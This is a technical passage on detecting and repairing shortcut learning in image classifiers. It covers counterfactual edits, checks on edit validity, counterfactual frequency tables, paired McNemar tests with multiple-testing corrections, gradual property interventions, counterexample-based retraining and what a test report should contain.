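Feature edits can test things that aren't confined to a region, such as lighting. But Detect needs a generator trained on the same kind of picture, and it edits generated pictures rather than the tester's own photographs. Changing one channel can also slightly alter other features. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* offers similar control with a diffusion model and does not need a specially labelled dataset.

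 That paper (2026) reports that its test cases reveal more informative failures than those of existing generators.

### Text-guided editors and their mistakes

Testers can also describe an edit in words and have a text-guided image editor make it. According to the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026), recent systems for removing objects typically locate the object from the text, outline it and inpaint the gap. To filter out bad results, developers measure how well the new image matches the instruction and how much the rest of the image changed.

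Ding and colleagues used two such editors, FLUX.2 Max and Gemini 3 Pro Image, to test models that answer questions about pictures. After each edit, a program outlines the target, aligns the original and edited pictures, and marks every pixel whose colour or local structure has clearly changed. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and less than 30% of those outside have changed. If an edit fails, the editor tries once more, and about a fifth of these second attempts pass.

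The 30% limit is too loose for testing a classifier's use of the background. If the target covers a fifth of the picture, changes outside it could affect almost a quarter of the whole picture. Copying the original pixels back outside the mask solves this, except where the object cast a shadow or glow.

Two people also judged 128 of the edits. The program's judgments matched one person's in 90% of cases and the other's in 95%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the second person accepted at least 112 of the edits, so a program that accepted every edit would have matched that person's judgments at least 87.5% of the time.

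For edits without a fixed region, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a way to tell where most of the change fell. The method multiplies the change at each pixel by 1 if the pixel belongs to the features that should decide the label and by −1 if it does not, then adds the results. If the changes total 30 on the bear and 50 on the snow, the sum is −20, so most of the change is in the background. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a label change after such an edit may indicate a shortcut.

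### Checking the pictures by eye and auditing the checks

Pixel counts cannot show whether a picture makes sense. *VibeEdit* (2026) grades edits with yes-or-no questions, several of which suit test pictures:

- Is the original object gone, and not just partly changed?
- Is the replacement clearly recognisable, and not a mixture of old and new?
- Is everything outside the target unchanged, with no copy of the object elsewhere?
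- Does the fill continue the surroundings without smears, holes or warped lines?

A classifier test also needs a label for the picture from someone who hasn't seen the original. This would catch the repainted polar bear even if the painting were flawless.

When there are thousands of pictures, a vision-language model may have to answer these questions, and it will sometimes accept a bad edit. So Alavi has people audit a random sample of the accepted edits. If they check 50 and find no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that at most about 6% of the accepted edits are bad.

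The limit δ can also be used to judge how far to trust the failures. If a share g of the accepted background edits changes the label, then by Alavi's reasoning the share among the valid edits is at most g/(1 − δ). If every bad edit changes the label, the share among the valid edits could be as low as (g − δ)/(1 − δ). With g = 30% and δ = 6%, that share is between about 26% and 32%, leaving aside the sampling error in g. If only 5% of the edits had changed the label, with the same δ, the failures could all have come from bad edits.

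## Judging the classifier from many test cases

Even when an edit is flawless, one flipped prediction is weak evidence about the classifier. If the top two labels score 0.41 and 0.40, almost any change to the picture can swap them. An unchanged prediction is also weak evidence, because the picture may not contain the shortcut. A tester therefore has to combine results from many pictures, which requires a way to match regions between them.

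### Counterfactual frequency tables

Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, match regions by name. Averaging maps by position would blur out a watermark that can be in any corner, but its name is the same wherever it appears. They build a table as follows:

1. A segmentation program divides each picture into segments and names them, for example "rock" or "tree".
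2. An edit changes one segment at a time by blurring it, shifting its colour or inpainting it.
3. The classifier labels each edited picture.
4. Every edit that changes the label adds one to the count for that segment's name.

A tester can make a separate table for each class. One network learned to recognise actions from training pictures in which climbers always appear on rock. For the climbing class, rock accounted for 46.2% of the label changes, trees for 11.7% and dirt for 6.7%.

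This suggests a rock shortcut, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 46.2% is a share of the flips, not of all the pictures, so six rock flips out of only 13 would give the same figure. Rock also often fills much of a climbing picture, and Hinns and Martens did not blur equally large areas of other content for comparison.

The edit can also hide a shortcut. For the diving class, whose training pictures are mostly underwater, only two flips involved water. Blurred water still looks like water, so the network may rely on water despite the low count. For rowing boats in ImageNet, Hinns and Martens instead used an inpainter to turn the water into grass. A ResNet-50's label changed for 68.8% of the river segments and 71.5% of the sea segments. But in at least one picture, the inpainter also altered people's faces and added text to the grass. Replacing the water with different water would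 show how many of the flips come from the inpainting.

Another experiment added watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures in a horse-and-zebra task. Removing the watermark changed the label in only 1.2% of all training pictures, which ranked it seventh among the segments, behind common ones such as trees and grass. When only the pictures in which the program had detected each segment were counted, the watermark ranked first at 24.5%, ahead of banners (23.8%) and rock (21.7%). A tester should report both figures, since the first depends on how common a segment is and the second may be based on a few dozen pictures.

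All these counts depend on how the regions are named. The general segmentation program had no name for watermarks, so the researchers had to prompt a second program with the word "watermark", which a tester would do only after suspecting one. The general program also often labelled zebras as horses. One shortcut can also be split across several names. Adding "mountain" and "stone wall" to "rock" raises its share from 46.2% to 56.5%. Names can mislead in other methods too. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found that a learned feature automatically named "tracks" stood for a central view down a receding railway track, not for rails anywhere in the picture.

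The follow-up by Hinns and Martens, *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, uses attributions instead of edits, so it can include pictures in which no single edit changes the label. In a similar test, the method clearly revealed a watermark once 15% of the zebra pictures carried one, while accuracy stayed fairly stable with up to 25% watermarked.

### A paired comparison on 200 images

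A frequency table can suggest a suspect region, but it doesn't show how often editing a different region would have changed the label. According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, most analyses of attribution maps also lack a statistical test for the whole dataset. A simple test compares two edits of the same picture.

Suppose a tester has 200 pictures and suspects a region of the background. In one copy of each picture, the tester edits the suspect region, and in another copy a control region of the same size, with the same infill. The suspect edit flips 34 predictions and the control edit flips 22, with 14 pictures in common:

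| | Control edit flips the label | Control edit does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect edit flips the label** | 14 | 20 |
| **Suspect edit does not** | 8 | 158 |

In 172 pictures both edits had the same result, so these pictures cannot show which edit has more effect. That leaves 20 against 8. If both edits were equally likely to flip a label, each of these 28 pictures would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

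p = 2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 8)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.036

where C(28, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 28. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. Treating the 34 and the 22 as if they came from separate sets of pictures would give a p of about 0.08, because that comparison doesn't take account of pictures that flip after almost any edit.

The result supports only the claim that, with this infill, editing the suspect region changes the label more often than editing the control region. The difference is 12 pictures, or 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 points, so the result doesn't show that the region's content caused all 34 flips. The p-value of 0.036 is not the probability that the region is harmless.

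The result is also fragile. Rejecting one of the 20 edited pictures as invalid raises p to 0.052. The 6% limit from the audit described earlier would allow 12 bad edits among the 200, and these could account for the whole excess if all 12 flipped the label and the control edits were sound.

### How a second infill could overturn the result

The control edits flipped the prediction on 11% of the pictures, more than twice the limit suggested earlier for control masks, so the tester should already suspect the infill. Suppose the first infill was grey, and the tester repeats the experiment with patches from other photographs. Now the suspect edit flips 19 predictions and the control edit flips 16, with 10 in common. The suspect edit alone flips 9 and the control edit alone flips 6, which gives a p-value of about 0.61.

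The tester can no longer claim that removing the region matters regardless of what replaces it. But the second result doesn't prove that the region has no effect. Its difference is 1.5 points, with an interval of about −2 to 5, so a true effect of 3 points would fit both experiments. More pictures would narrow both intervals. If the difference with grey stays near 6 points and the second difference stays near 1, the grey patches probably caused most of the excess.

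It is best to decide before testing whether both infills must give a significant result or only one. A tester who requires p below 0.05 with both needs no further correction. A tester who reports the better of the two results has had two chances to succeed and should double the p-value, so 0.036 becomes 0.072.

### Testing many regions

A false alarm also becomes more likely as more regions are tested. If ten harmless regions each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 for ten regions. With 28 informative pictures, a split of 20 against 8 would then no longer be statistically significant, and the tester would need at least 22 against 6.

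Holm's correction is less strict and gives the same protection. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, where m is the number of tests, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For five regions with p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.036 and 0.30, the first three thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167. The first two regions pass and the third fails, so the last three are not significant. Alavi uses this correction when comparing suspected shortcuts with edits known to be irrelevant.

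No correction helps if the tester finds a region and tests it on the same pictures. A search such as SEDC stops when a removal changes the label, so repeating that removal will change the label every time. The tester should use one set of pictures to find a suspected cue, such as "snow", and a new set to test it. Near-duplicates, such as ten scans of one patient, don't give independent results, so it is safer to choose one scan per patient.

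### Changing a property gradually

Some properties suspected of influencing a classifier, such as the colour of an animal's fur, are not regions that can be removed. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (WACV 2026), Penzel and Denzler instead change a property in small steps and track the classifier's output.

A text-guided diffusion model makes the edits. While removing noise from a picture, it estimates the noise once with the instruction, e(c), and once without it, e(∅). In simplified form, it combines the two as

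e(∅) + s × [e(c) − e(∅)]

A larger s makes the picture follow the instruction more closely. If the instruction is to darken the fur, raising s from 1 to 15 produces a series of pictures in which the fur goes from light to dark. The score for the property is the average absolute change in the output per step. A score of 0.01 means an average change of one percentage point.

Ignoring the direction matters when an effect reverses. Penzel and Denzler give the example of a young person whose brown hair gradually turns grey and then white. An age classifier may predict an older person for grey hair and a younger one again for white hair, because white is also a fashionable dye. Comparing only the first and last pictures would miss this reversal.

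Chance can also produce a high score. To check for this, the method shuffles the outputs among the steps 10,000 times and compares the resulting scores with the original, using a threshold of 0.01.

The researchers tried it on three networks that distinguish cats from dogs. Two had learned from data in which fur colour matched the label. For a picture of a light-furred dog, the results were:

| Network | Score for fur colour | Label flips | Score for background brightness | Label flips |
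|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Trained on dark cats and light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Trained on dark dogs and light cats | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

All six effects were significant, even a background effect of 0.006 percentage points per step, so significance didn't distinguish the biased networks from the unbiased one. On this picture, the fur scores barely distinguished them either, but the flips did. The average scores over all the test pictures of dark-furred cats differed more clearly, at 0.0015 for the unbiased network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

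Each of these tests uses a series of edits to one picture, so a significant result does not extend to other pictures. The result can also come from a side effect of the editing, for example if the editor darkens the whole scene along with the fur. A person can check the series for this by eye, and a second series that changes only the lighting would be a useful control.

Penzel and Denzler also blended coloured patches into pictures of melanoma, since such patches often appear in pictures of harmless moles. A ResNet18 trained on data with this bias scored 0.00531, compared with 0.00061 for one trained without it, and the patches changed the biased network's average prediction from melanoma to harmless. Across four network designs, the score predicted whether adding a patch would change the label with an accuracy of 92.9 to 95.5%, while six attribution methods reached 72.8 to 80.3%. This comparison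 favours the new score, because it is calculated from the network's outputs during the same edits whose effect it has to predict. The method can confirm a suspected shortcut but cannot find an unknown one, because the user has to name the property to test.

### Repairing a classifier with generated counterexamples

Once a shortcut has held up with several infills and on new pictures, a developer may want to remove it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) proposes a way to do so. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues, and the name now also stands for classifiers that give right answers for the wrong reason. The method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), works in rounds:

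1. For each training picture, a diffusion-based generator makes a version that the classifier assigns to a different class.
2. A teacher, such as a human expert, compares the two versions and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it has not, the new picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on the enlarged data.

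Suppose a network has learned to associate blond hair with women. When the generator tries to turn a blond woman into "not blond", it may produce a blond man. The teacher labels him "blond", which adds a counterexample to the training data.

Held-out pictures usually contain the same shortcut, so the developer chooses the best round by feedback accuracy. This is the share of generated pictures in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed.

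The researchers tested CFKD on five tasks. They measured accuracy for each of the two classes with and without the shortcut feature, and they report the mean of these four accuracies as the average group accuracy.

| Task | Shortcut | Before (%) | Best other method (%) | CFKD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
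| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Hospital the sample came from | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on four of the five, even though the other correction methods that need shortcut labels received perfect ones. But the teacher was a second network trained on data without the artificial shortcut. A developer with such data could train the classifier on it directly, so the table shows what CFKD can do with an excellent teacher. A human teacher also improved the network on the squares, while a teacher that answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance. The gains therefore came from the teacher's judgements, not just from the extra pictures.

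The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found CFKD best on six of nine datasets. Its two authors also worked on the original paper, and its CFKD results for the five tasks above are identical to the original ones, so it isn't independent confirmation. The new evidence comes from four variants in which only one class was strongly linked to the shortcut. CFKD came first on two of these and second on another. On the tissue samples, average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, while accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not tell what had gone wrong, partly because judging the generated tissue requires medical expertise.

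In Bender and colleagues' method, the teacher makes one decision for each kind of change instead of one for each picture. In a classifier for freight and passenger cars, the method found a shortcut involving railway tracks. Correcting the shortcut raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors.

### Retesting after a repair

A repaired classifier may have learned to ignore snow only in pictures with one generator's fine texture. A retest with the same generator would then not detect that the classifier still uses snow in ordinary photographs. The same applies to a classifier retrained and retested with grey patches.

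The best retest uses unedited pictures in which the shortcut is absent or points to the wrong class, such as polar bears in zoos. The reproducibility study tested its repaired networks on unedited pictures, including 1,700 tissue samples in each of the four groups. Such pictures can be scarce, and the smallest group for blond hair had only 165. If there are too few, the tester can edit pictures with a different method from the one used in the repair, such as pasting in backgrounds from real photographs after a repair with a diffusion model. The retest should use pictures that were not used in the search or the repair. Running the paired comparison on both the old and the new classifier shows how much has changed.

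The tester should also repeat the tests for every other suspect, because a repair can make some predictions worse. Alavi explains this with a model that adds up votes from each feature. Suppose the bear's shape contributes 1 vote for "polar bear", a watermark adds 1 when present, and the background adds 1.5 if it is snow and subtracts 1.5 if it is grass. A bear on grass with a watermark gets 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the label is right. After a repair that removes only the watermark's influence, the total is −0.5 and the label is wrong, because the watermark had been compensating for the other shortcut, the background. In Alavi's model, accuracy in the worst group never falls when a repair covers more shortcuts, but accuracy in other groups can.

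### What a clean result does not show

If the suspect edit flips none of 200 new pictures, the flip rate for pictures of this kind is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the region and edit tested. A random sample may also not contain the shortcut. If the shortcut occurs in 1% of pictures, the chance that none of the 200 has it is about 13%.

Testing one region at a time can also miss shortcuts that matter together. If the bear's shape contributes 1.5 votes and two shortcuts contribute 1 each, reversing either shortcut alone leaves 1.5 votes for the right label, but reversing both leaves −0.5. Testing the main suspected shortcuts in pairs would reveal this.

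*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that the usual tests of a repaired model mainly confirm that it avoids the known shortcut. They don't show that it now uses the right features, and it may have switched to a shortcut that nobody has tested for.

### What a test report should contain

Hinns and Martens suggest adding frequency tables to model cards, the short documents that describe a model to its users. A table alone isn't enough for someone else to judge the test. The attribution checklist described earlier covers how a map was made, and a report on test cases should add:

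- the exact version of the classifier, the expected label for each kind of edit, and the failure rule the tester set before running it
- the source of the pictures, and how many the tester dropped because the classifier mislabelled them, the program found no region or the edit was invalid
- whether the same pictures served to find the region and to test it
- the suspect and control edits for every infill, with randomly chosen examples
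- the four counts of the paired comparison for every infill, with the size of the difference, its confidence interval and the p-value
- every region, infill and setting that the tester tried, including those that showed nothing, and the correction for multiple tests
- how many edits people checked by eye, and how many they rejected
- after a repair, the pictures and the generator that the developer used for it

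The four counts take up little space and let a reader recompute the p-value and see that a single doubtful picture would push it above 0.05. If a report gave only "34 of 200 predictions flipped, p = 0.036", readers would see neither how easily the p-value could cross that threshold nor the 22 flips in the control.
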